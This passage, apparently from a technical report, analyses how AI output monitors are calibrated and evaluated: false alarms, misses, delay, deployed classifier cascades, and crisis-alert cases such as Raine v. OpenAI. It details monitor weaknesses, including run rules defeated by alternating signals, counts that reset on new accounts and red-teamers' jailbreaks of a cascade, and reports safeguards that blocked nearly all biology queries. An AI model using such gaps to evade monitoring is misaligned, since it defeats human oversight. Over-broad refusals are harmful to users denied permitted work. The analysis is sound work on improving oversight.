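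An update to the model can have the same effect on a probe, because it changes the activations the probe reads. According to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), probes still ranked inputs correctly after such updates, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms no longer gave that rate. Resetting the threshold on harmless inputs worked only if they came from the same population as the original calibration data. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested probes under 12 kinds of update. Lowering the model's numerical precision to save computation was mostly harmless, but fine-tuning often made the probes less accurate. When a probe becomes less accurate, the operator may have to retrain it rather than just reset the threshold.

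The duration may need to change as well. If a new model splits words into more tokens, three tokens in a row cover less text, and one misleading word is more likely to complete a run. Recalibrating only the threshold can restore the false alarm rate, but the resulting pair of threshold and duration may miss more hazards than another pair would.

Recalibrating constantly would take a lot of data, since a 0.1% limit requires at least 999 harmless sequences from the new traffic each time. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), on monitoring the tools that AI agents use, suggests measuring how far the traffic has shifted and recalibrating when the shift approaches the size at which the old threshold exceeded its limit in tests.

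A monitor can take time to detect that a model's error rate has passed its limit. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the error rate using a small number of human labels and predictions from another model. In one test, the error rate passed its limit at step 280. This method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the comparison method did so at about step 530.

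*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) sets out what to do after such an alarm. The operator records the new mix of traffic and labels fresh examples from it, using some to update the probes and others to calibrate them. The operator deploys the update only if its recall and false alarms on a third set of examples are close to their levels before the change, and then recalibrates the detector that watches for changes. If no update passes, the operator labels more examples up to a fixed budget, and after that fine-tunes the underlying safety classifier.

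## Measuring false alarms, misses and delay

A 1% limit on false alarms allows far more alerts when it applies to tokens than to conversations. Suppose a monitor reads 20,000 harmless conversations in a day, each with five responses of 300 tokens. Its rule fires on 600 of these tokens, which are spread across 120 responses in 90 conversations.

| Case | False alarms | Harmless cases | False alarm rate |
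|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 600 | 30,000,000 | 0.002% |
| Response | 120 | 100,000 | 0.12% |
| Conversation | 90 | 20,000 | 0.45% |
| Day | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All four rates are correct, but which is most useful depends on what an alert does. The rate per response matters most if an alert cuts off a reply, and the rate per conversation matters most if it suspends a conversation. A manager staffing a review team needs the number of alerts per day. The rate per sequence, which Schirmer and colleagues use, suits a monitor that stops the text at its first alert.

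If a rule wrongly flags 1.2% of conversations at random, someone who has 200 harmless conversations a year has a 91% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, false alarms are less evenly spread across users. Corll found that the peak-plus-accumulation rule's false alarms came from role-play, discussions of what AI can do, and fiction with authority figures, so a novelist would get many more than the average user.

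A count of interruptions also doesn't show how much harmless content each one withholds. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) therefore reports both the share of harmless streams that the guard interrupts and the share of harmless video frames that reach the viewer. For a chatbot, the equivalent of the second measure is the share of harmless text that reaches the reader.

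### Several alerts on one event

A monitor that keeps running after an alert can raise several alerts for the same hazard. Suppose it raises ten alerts during one hazardous passage and one alert on each of ten harmless responses. Half of its alerts are correct, but it has found only one hazard and raised ten false alarms.

To avoid this distortion, the operator can define an event as a continuous hazardous passage and merge passages separated by only a few tokens. All alerts within one event count as a single detection, and the delay is measured to the first alert. Repeated false alerts on one harmless passage likewise count as one false alarm. A long permitted gap, however, can merge two separate hazards and hide that the monitor missed one of them.

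### Precision when hazards are rare

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on the base rate π, the recall R and the false alarm rate F:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

In Corll's test, the rule had a recall of 90.8%, a false alarm rate of 1.20% and a precision of 81.5%. Corll cites the precision as evidence that the rule's phrase lists are specific enough for production use. But precision also depends on how common attacks are, and they made up about 5.5% of the test set. The next table applies the same error rates to a service with a million conversations a day.

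| Base rate | Hazards caught per day | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | about 50,000 | about 11,400 | 81.5% |
| 1% | about 9,100 | about 11,900 | 43% |
| 0.1% | about 910 | about 12,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | about 91 | about 12,000 | 0.75% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all conversations are harmless in every row. At the lowest base rate, reviewers would read about 130 false alerts for each correct one. At two minutes per alert, that is about 400 hours a day, or fifty people on eight-hour shifts, to find 91 hazardous conversations. For half of the alerts to be correct, the rule would have to flag only about one in 11,000 harmless conversations, instead of one in 83.

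Written as a ratio, the formula gives π/(1 − π) multiplied by R/F correct alerts for each false one. Only R/F depends on the monitor, so the base rate does not change which of two monitors has the higher precision. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for made-up citations, found that the ranking of the tools barely changed as the base rate varied from 1% to 5%. At a realistic 2%, however, one in every 6 to 10 flags from the best tools was correct. For the least precise tools, fewer than one in 35 was correct, even though these tools caught at least 87% of the made-up citations.

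A duration condition therefore improves precision if it cuts false alarms by a larger factor than it cuts recall. When Li and colleagues raised the required number of harmful tokens from 1 to 10, R/F rose from about 7 to about 60.

A test that assumes too high a base rate can make a detector look far more precise than it would be in real use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can tell from an AI agent's early steps that it will end up doing something unethical. It assumes a base rate of 8%, taken from malicious user queries, and acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for the rate at which models misbehave. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate would have a precision of 44% at that base rate, but only 0.09% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

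Even at 8%, no tested model had both a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%. Gemma 3 27B missed 14% of the unethical cases, but only 35% of its alerts were correct. All of GPT-5.4's alerts were correct, but it missed 31% of the unethical cases.

### Confidence limits for rare errors

Corll's rule flagged none of the 60 harmless conversations that contained a single suspicious turn. Corll takes this as confirmation that isolated suspicious phrases do not trigger a block, but the result rules out only false-alarm rates above about 5%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 5%, a test of 60 conversations would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). When n cases produce no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3/n.

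A single error is almost as uninformative. In the video test, one interruption among 225 harmless streams gives a false alarm rate of 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08% to 2.47%. A test of this size cannot distinguish between two guards that both have rates below 2%, though it can easily distinguish a rate of 0.4% from one of 16%. Corll's larger sample of 10,066 puts the false alarm rate between about 1.0% and 1.4%, or 10,000 to 14,000 false alerts per million harmless conversations.

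Comparing two strict rules takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, an operator needs about 47,000 harmless responses for each rule. Running both rules on the same responses reduces this number, because differences between responses then affect both rules alike.

These calculations assume independent cases that resemble future traffic. Sixty conversations written from one template provide less information than sixty unrelated ones. A change of data can also matter more than sampling error. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) set the thresholds of three monitors to flag at most 5% of 1,703 harmless responses. On harmless responses from one dataset, the same thresholds flagged 4.8%, 8.3% and 8.6%. Sampling error in the original 5% is about one percentage point either way, so it probably does not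 explain the two higher figures.

### Finding the misses

Reviewers find false alarms because they read what the monitor flags. They seldom read anything else, so misses usually go unnoticed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), on errors in AI-generated labels, describes an audit with this gap. Researchers drew 1,000 job advertisements at random and read the 26 that a classifier had labelled as remote work. They found nine mistakes, but did not read the other 974 advertisements, so they could not measure misses. In a separate set of LinkedIn data, misses caused all of the bias in the results.

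Reading unflagged output at random works poorly when hazards are rare. In the example service with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about nine hazardous conversations a day go unflagged, or roughly one in 100,000 unflagged conversations. Reviewers who read 10,000 of these at random would find no hazardous ones about 90% of the time. They would have to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

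An audit that finds no hazards can also seem more reassuring than it should. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) distinguishes the miss rate, which is the share of relevant items that are missed, from the share of all items that are both relevant and missed. Finding no hazards in 10,000 unflagged conversations limits the second share to about 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million. But the monitor catches only 91 hazards per million conversations, so the miss rate could still be as high as about 77%. The actual miss rate in this example is 9%.

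**Sampling near the threshold.** Reviewers can find more misses by reading more of the conversations that almost triggered an alert. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged conversations score just below the threshold and contain seven of the nine hazards. If reviewers read 5,000 of the near-threshold conversations and 5,000 of the rest, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one hazard. They read a quarter of the near-threshold group, so each hazard found there counts as four in the estimated total. Each hazard found in the rest counts as about 194, because they read only about one in 194 of those conversations.

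*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method at Pinterest. It measures the share of views that go to prohibited content, so posts with more views count for more. The system samples posts in proportion to views and a risk score, then corrects for the unequal chances of selection. In three policy areas, this sampling raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

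Favouring risky posts too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting the sample by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Weighting it by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with simple weighting, because a few low-scoring posts with huge corrections dominated the result. The method also finds few hazards that the score misses entirely, such as messages in a private code.

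Mistakes in labelling the sample add another problem. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of posts break a policy and the labelling model wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless posts, about half of the violations it reports are false. They give the standard correction,

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f),

where f is the labeller's false alarm rate and r its recall. With a measured share of 0.19%, an r of 90% and an f of 0.1%, the true share is 0.1%. If the operator had wrongly estimated f at 0.05%, the answer would be 0.16%. At one hazard in 100,000, a labeller with an f of 0.1% would produce about 100 false positives for each real hazard, so people would have to check every positive.

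**Planted test cases.** An operator can insert a known number of hazardous examples into the monitored stream and count how many the monitor catches. This measures a miss rate directly and can also test whether reviewers respond correctly. But the result applies only to the kinds of hazard the operator thought to plant. The examples should vary in length, since long ones reveal little about how often a run rule misses short hazards. Even if the monitor catches all 100 of 100 planted cases, its miss rate on such cases could still be about 3%.

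**Outside reports.** Users and independent researchers can report hazards that neither the monitor nor its operator anticipated. Dobi and colleagues explain that such reports are incomplete because people under-report many harms, some do not report content they were looking for, and rare categories produce too few reports to track. At Pinterest, confirmed reports correlated only weakly with the measured share of violations. Someone who obtains weapon instructions from a chatbot has even less reason to report them, so the monitor may miss many such outputs even when few are reported.

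### Delay and missed hazards

As in the hallucination tests, an average delay that leaves out missed hazards favours monitors that catch only the easy ones. Suppose monitor A catches five of ten hazards, each after two tokens. Monitor B catches the same five just as quickly and four more after 20 tokens each. The average delay is two tokens for A and ten for B, although B is at least as good on every hazard.

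Reporting the share of all hazards caught within a given number of tokens removes this bias. Both monitors catch 50% within two tokens, but within 20 tokens B catches 90% while A still catches 50%. This measure also avoids assigning an arbitrary delay to each miss.

Zibakhsh and colleagues' results show the bias in real monitors. They tested three monitors on the 813 marked responses from the StreamGuard test: Qwen3Guard-Stream, a probe called SingProbe, and their own monitor, ToRA, which shares most of its computation with the model writing the text.

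| Monitor | False alarm limit | Responses caught | First alert within the marked passage | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 5% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 7 tokens |
| SingProbe | 5% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 7 tokens |
| ToRA | 5% | 83.6% | 75.6% | 5 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 1% | 61.0% | 43.3% | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 1% | 48.5% | 37.0% | 12 tokens |
| ToRA | 1% | 59.5% | 50.2% | 8.3 tokens |

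At the 1% limit, SingProbe seems faster than Qwen3Guard-Stream but misses more than half of the responses. Its 12-token median must exclude those misses, because if all 813 responses were counted, the median response would have no alert. ToRA's delays may be shorter partly because its rule needs only one high score, while Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two in a row.

The share caught can be just as misleading when reported without the delay. An early version of ToRA, trained without labels for where the unsafe text began, caught 85.0% of the responses at the 5% limit, slightly more than the final version. But its median delay was 25 tokens, compared with 5 for the final version.

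Reporting on-time alerts, late alerts and misses together prevents both mistakes. In Kavumba and colleagues' test of the largest models, StreamGuard missed fewer responses and raised more alerts on time than Qwen3Guard-Stream, but it would look slightly worse if judged only by its share of late alerts. An alert should count as on time if it comes before the harm reaches someone. If a service holds back 40 tokens before display, an alert 30 tokens after the harmful text begins is still on time.

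Alerts that come before any unsafe text, like those Fang and colleagues observed, also count as on time in such a test. Reporting them separately shows how much of a monitor's apparent speed depends on them.

### Whether acting on the alarm helped

Responding to a monitor's alarms can do more harm than good, even when the monitor is accurate and fast. *RESCUE*, from October 2026, measures this for AI models that control simulated robots. The researchers saved the simulation's state at regular checkpoints, then restored it and compared what happened with and without an intervention. They also used ordinary records of the robots' attempts to calculate how much is lost by stopping a robot and restarting its task.

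In this calculation, a restart counts as a loss of 1, and the running time of a typical successful attempt counts as a loss of 0.1. One monitor used a run rule, which raised an alarm when the robot's hand had barely moved for a set number of checkpoints. With one of the robot models, it caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. Each correct alarm therefore saved an average of 87 steps, which reduced the loss by about 0.09. Each false alarm increased the loss by about 1.24, because it added a restart and a new attempt that might also fail.

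The highest false alarm rate at which the monitor pays its way is

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × s/c,

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures caught, s is the saving per correct alarm and c is the cost per false alarm. With p at 13.7%, f* is 1.01%. The operators' threshold was meant to give 5% false alarms and in fact gave 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, about 121 correct alarms would save the equivalent of 11 restarts, while 63 false alarms would cost the equivalent of 78.

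Even for an ideal monitor that recognised every failure at the first step, the highest tolerable false alarm rate was 3.3% with this robot model and 2.4% with the other. The real monitors scored favourably on the usual measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but no monitor did better than never intervening in any of the 15 comparisons of cost.

Part of the gap comes from how failures were defined. Every failed attempt ran to the 220-step limit, so a score that only counted steps could perfectly separate failures from successes once the attempts were over. Timing scores also need a baseline. Many alarms came after the last point at which the robot had a good chance of recovering, but with one robot model, so did about 73% of randomly timed alarms.

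Studies of language-model agents support the same distinction. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, these interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while another agent's fell by at most about four percentage points.

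They explain the difference with a condition. If intervening rescues a share r of the runs that would have failed and ruins a share q of those that would have succeeded, it helps only when the original failure rate exceeds q/(r + q). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and q about 56%, so the failure rate had to exceed 82%. The actual failure rate was 89%, and the best intervention in the full test raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. The pilot's estimate of q comes from few successful runs, so it is much less certain than the formula.

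Better calibration of the failure score does not solve this. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed agents' runs from the same point with different actions. Among cases with failure scores above 0.7, handing the task to an expert was best in 46% and giving up was best in 48%. The scores of the two groups were intermixed, so no threshold could separate them. In a live test on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the results of intervening handed tasks over less often than one that used failure scores (35% against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%).

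A retry can also succeed merely because it is another attempt. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a paper on coding agents, therefore recommends allowing the same number of attempts when comparing responses to an alarm.

The 1.01% limit does not apply to text. In the robot simulations, a missed failure wasted at most 220 steps, worth less than a quarter of a restart, whereas missed instructions for a weapon could lead to deaths. Failures were also more than a thousand times as common as hazards are at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The break-even calculation still works for text if s is the harm that an average correct alert prevents and c is the harm that a false alarm causes. With Corll's error rates and that base rate, acting on alerts is worthwhile if s is more than about 132 times c.

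A late alert prevents only part of the harm, and sometimes none. Estimating s is harder for text than for robots. An operator can restore an unfinished reply and compare continuations with and without the intervention, but cannot tell from this whether the user would have reworded the request or found the answer elsewhere.

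## What deployed systems and reported failures show

Companies rarely publish how their alert rules perform in real use. When they do, they usually report how often a monitor fires but not what it misses. Court cases reveal more about what a company did after an alert, but only for accounts where something terrible happened.

### A cascade on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Of every million requests, the probe passed about 55,000 to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged about 500. If every probe alert had blocked a reply, users would have faced about 110 times as many refusals.

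An alert from the probe uses computing time but does not by itself cause a refusal. In an earlier version of the cascade, the first stage was a small classifier that used about a third as much compute per request as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. If one reading by the second classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage used 0.33 units per request and the second an average of 0.1, so the first stage accounted for 77% of the total. A probe uses almost no compute, so the later cascade needs only about 0.055 units per request, an eighth as much. Doubling the share of requests that the probe passes on would roughly double the compute used, but would add only those refusals that the second classifier agreed to.

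If the first stage misses a hazard, however, the second classifier never checks the request. If the probe sends 95% of hazards to the second stage, which flags 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. For the earlier cascade, the researchers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. A strict duration condition makes little sense at that stage because it would save some computing time but permanently miss short hazards. The moving average that smooths the probe's scores is a mild version of such a condition.

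For requests that reach the second classifier, the final score is 55% of the probe's logit plus 45% of the classifier's. If the probe gives a logit of 3 (a probability of 95%) and the classifier gives −5 (under 1%), the result is −0.6, or 35%. A low enough classifier score can thus outweigh a high probe score, but a very high probe score still raises the final score.

The flagged share of about 0.05% of requests includes correct alerts, so it is an upper limit on the false alarm rate per request. It doesn't measure misses. The evidence on misses comes from people whom Anthropic asked to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Attackers had found five such methods in 569,000 attempts on the earlier cascade. At that rate, they would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time,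 so the comparison does not establish that the newer system is harder to beat. The number of successful methods is also not a miss rate, because one method can produce any number of harmful replies.

How much refusals fell is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published for the first version of these classifiers. But their comparison of systems lists 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for the cascade without a probe. By those numbers, the probe greatly reduced the compute needed for monitoring but did not reduce refusals.

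### Safeguards that were too broad on purpose

An operator may accept many false alarms when a miss could be catastrophic. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards hand some requests to a less capable model. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described them as conservatively tuned and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

That percentage is not comparable with the 0.05% above, because one session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests and the alerts were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The two systems also cover different subjects.

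The interruptions were spread unevenly, which the average doesn't show. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so that people in other fields could start using it while researchers refined the classifier. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, dropped from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The safeguards must therefore have stopped more than a third of the questions. Since these are exam questions, hardly any of those alerts can have prevented harm.

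In August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules defining what its biology classifier should catch and had then retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same percentage for Fable 5.1, released in September, and adds that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic attributes the improvement in biology to a better classifier and mentions no change to a duration condition.

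The company also checked that the retrained classifier still generally triggered on harmful content and on dual-use content, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications. It did not publish a miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 85% fall in alerts came from removing false alarms and how much, if any, came from missing hazards.

Waiting would not filter out some of the remaining false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Text the user never typed can therefore cause a block. A user who then switches back to Fable 5 may trigger the same safeguard again if the original request is still in the conversation.

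### Alerts on the whole service

An operator may also want an alert when the share of flagged outputs rises across a service, for instance because an update has weakened a model's refusals or a new jailbreak is spreading. Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, a manual on running online services, has a compound rule for a similar problem, a rise in failed requests.

The rule starts from a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the error budget. The burn rate is the current share of failures divided by the allowed share, so a burn rate of 1 uses up the budget in 30 days. In Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, the alert requires a burn rate of 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so an hour at that rate uses 14.4/720, or 2%, of the budget.

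A second pair of windows, one of six hours and one of 30 minutes, detects lower failure rates. Its threshold is 5% of the budget used in six hours, a burn rate of 0.05 × 720/6 = 6. With a 0.1% budget, the thresholds for the two pairs are failure rates of 1.44% and 0.6%. The table shows how long each pair takes to raise an alert if failures begin suddenly and continue at a steady rate.

| Share of requests failing | One hour and five minutes | Six hours and 30 minutes |
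|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 10% | 9 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 2% | 43 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 1% | never | 3.6 hours |
| 0.5% | never | never |

The rule's delay therefore depends on how severe the failure is. A severe failure fills the long window's allowance within a minute, while a mild one takes longer. An ordinary one-hour duration condition would make the operator wait an hour in both cases.

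The short window mainly determines when the alert ends. Suppose 10% of requests fail for ten minutes and the service then recovers. The one-hour average stays above 1.44% for another 51 minutes, so an alert based on it alone would keep calling engineers after the problem was over. The five-minute average falls below the threshold about four minutes after the recovery. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* warns that no rule can have perfect precision and recall and also start and end its alerts instantly.

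Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, explains that the calculation needs only a count of bad events and a count of all events, so an operator can apply it to flagged AI outputs. If the allowed share is 0.05%, the higher threshold is 0.72%. A service with 100,000 outputs an hour would then need 720 flags within an hour and 60 within the last five minutes to trigger the alert. With only 1,000 outputs an hour, the five-minute window contains about 83 outputs, and a single flag exceeds 0.72%. The alert then depends almost entirely on reaching eight flags in an hour.

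An error budget suits outputs that a service can tolerate in small numbers, such as rude remarks, but not instructions for a weapon, where even one failure matters. The error rate also does not show the cause of a rise, which could be an attack, a faulty classifier or a harmless trend among users. Because the rate is averaged over all users, it would rise by only 0.05 percentage points if one person received 50 flagged replies in an hour on the larger service.

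Current alerting tools also offer a plain run rule. Grafana Labs' *Pending period and keep firing for* describes a pending period, which works like the on-delay of an industrial alarm. With one check a minute and a pending period of five minutes, the condition must hold for five checks in a row. The pending period also prevents alerts caused by a single reading taken before all the data has arrived. A second setting, like an off-delay, keeps the alert active for a short time after the condition ends.

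The pending period has the usual weakness of a run rule. If the failure rate alternates between 4% one minute and 0% the next, a rule that requires five consecutive one-minute rates above 1.44% never raises an alert. The two-window rule does, because the five-minute average never falls below 1.6% and the hourly average reaches 2%.

### Rules that follow one person

Instagram has a public rule triggered by repeated searches. The service blocks searches clearly associated with suicide or self-harm and shows sources of help instead. Since early 2026, it has also notified parents who use its supervision tools when their teenager attempts several such searches within a short time. It introduced the alerts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada and expanded them worldwide by 13 August.

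In *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), Meta describes its threshold for alerting parents only as "a few searches within a short period of time". It chose this threshold after analysing searches on Instagram and consulting its advisers on suicide and self-harm. Meta's reason for not alerting parents more readily is that too many unnecessary alerts "could make the notifications less useful overall". It accepts that some alerts will still reach parents without real cause for concern.

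Instagram thus uses a single-event rule to block searches and a count rule for its more intrusive response. This is sensible, but a block can keep the count rule from triggering, because a teenager may stop searching or look elsewhere while still in danger.

Meta is preparing similar alerts for teenagers' conversations with its AI. A rule based on counting searches would not apply directly to conversations, because one conversation about a friend's death could contain dozens of relevant messages in a few minutes. Counting the separate days or conversations with flags would measure persistence better, but it would delay the alert.

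OpenAI uses human review as its second condition. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults choose someone to be told about a possible crisis. When the automated system detects talk of self-harm that may indicate a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case, and ChatGPT notifies the contact only if they share the concern. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. It also alerts parents to signs of acute distress on a linked teenager's account. The announcement gives no minimum number of messages for either alert.

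Human review is the better second condition when one explicit message could be the only warning, but it takes staff time. *ChatGPT Adds 'Trusted Contact' Feature to Send Alerts When Conversations Get Dangerous* cites OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that 0.15% of weekly users expressed a risk of self-harm or suicide. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. If all of them had enrolled in a trusted-contact feature, reviewers would have had to assess about 7,000 people an hour. The automated stage therefore needs a much narrower criterion than "any sign of risk".

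### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, contains unusually detailed figures about a monitor's scores. These figures are allegations, and the filings described here include no court ruling on them.

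The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, a total Fortune (2025) also reported. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The family's lawyers allege that the systems never stopped a conversation with the user, although OpenAI had the technology to do so and used it to block requests for copyrighted text.

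Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied in court that it was responsible for the teenager's death, saying the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also argued that his full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it.

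If the alleged figures are right, almost any rule would have flagged the account. A single-score rule with a threshold of 90% would have fired 23 times. A rule requiring ten flagged messages in a week would have fired by April at the latest, and one requiring three might have fired in December. A persistence rule could have helped rank the account by urgency, but it was not needed to detect it.

The type of persistence rule would have mattered, though. The complaint also alleges that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If a chat means one message, roughly 1% of messages were flagged both in winter and in April. A rule based on the share of flagged messages, or on an average over all messages, would have shown almost no change while the weekly count of flagged messages rose nearly tenfold. But a count can also rise simply because someone uses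 a chatbot more.

The last photograph he sent, of a noose, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm. A monitor that scored only that image would not have flagged it under any alert rule. A count over the preceding week would still have been high, so an alert on the account could have remained active.

Whether such an alert would have changed the outcome depends on the response attached to it. On the alleged facts, the response to the flags was a larger weakness than the flagging itself. By OpenAI's account, he had already received more than 100 suggestions to seek help, so an alert that produced another one would have added little. An alert could instead have led OpenAI to contact his parents or ask trained staff to read the conversations. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, a summary of news coverage, reports that OpenAI said at the time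 it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

The case cannot show how well a rule based on his pattern would work for other people. The lawsuit was filed because he died, and there are no comparable figures for users who had two, 10 or 20 flagged messages a week and came to no harm. More than a million people a week show some sign of risk, so a rule of three flags a week could select a very large number of them. Many might benefit from a gentle response, but the right threshold for contacting a parent depends on figures that only OpenAI could supply.

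### The account banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the police, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system detected it. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that staff had also considered a referral to the police but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). The letter does not include any scores or the number of flagged messages.

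The victims' lawsuits give a different account of the review. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The complaints filed in September allege that the team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators. OpenAI denies that the head of that team took part in the original decision and that political or public relations factors played any role. British Columbia's lawsuit also alleges a recommendation to contact the authorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly apologised for the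 failure to report the account.

Both sides agree that the monitor raised an alert and that people reviewed it. A duration condition on the first account could not have improved that alert and might have delayed it. The disputed decision came later, when staff or executives applied a stricter rule to the same evidence.

That later rule was itself a compound "and" rule, since a threat had to be both credible and imminent. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence even when an attack could be near. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account.

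Persistence does matter for what happened after the ban. The suspect opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police had released the suspect's name. The company had a system for recognising people who return after a ban, but it did not recognise the suspect. A per-account count of flags restarts at zero when someone opens a new account, so a ban can erase the history that a persistence rule needs. If the earlier flag had carried over to the second account, a much weaker signal could have triggered a review. It is unclear whether the second account's conversations contained such a signal.

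Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* quotes a post in which OpenAI acknowledged that a message can seem harmless alone while a pattern within or across conversations suggests something more concerning. O'Leary also commits OpenAI to better detection of returning offenders and to periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use for violence.

Looser referral criteria will also lead to police referrals for people who planned nothing. Suppose one in 10,000 accounts that reach reviewers belongs to a future attacker, and the criteria select 90% of such accounts and 5% of the harmless ones. The police would then receive about 555 harmless accounts for each dangerous one. The real ratio could be much higher or lower. O'Leary's letter does not give the number of accounts reviewed for violence or the number that the new criteria would send to the police.

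## How people respond to frequent alerts

Hospital staff dealt with frequent alarms long before anyone reviewed flagged AI output. A patient monitor sounds an alarm when a vital sign, such as heart rate or blood oxygen level, crosses a limit. A delay before the alarm is a run rule, like the delay timers in industrial plants.

### What alarm delays have achieved in hospitals

*Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (Arora, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 14-second delay would have reduced false alarms in an intensive care unit by 50%, and a 19-second delay by 67%. A five-second delay would have reduced a trauma unit's alarms by 49%. All three figures were calculated from the lengths of past alarms, and no hospital had tried these delays.

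The first two figures come from a 2009 article reprinted in Görges (2011), *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care*. During 200 hours in a 12-bed unit in Utah, an observer logged 1,214 alarms from 22 patients on ventilators. Qualified staff acted on 23% of the alarms within five minutes and ignored 41%. For the other 36%, no qualified person came. Of the 934 alarms that got no response, 51% ended within 14 seconds and 67% within 19 seconds.

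The 934 alarms were not necessarily false, because the classification depends on what staff did rather than what the patient needed. The delay would also have affected useful alarms. About 547 of all the alarms ended within 15 seconds, and roughly 480 to 510 of those had no response. Staff acted on the rest, very roughly 40 to 70 of the 280 alarms that got a response. In 77 cases, someone fixed the problem before the alarm ended, so some of the short alarms may have been short only because help came quickly. A delay would have made that help come later.

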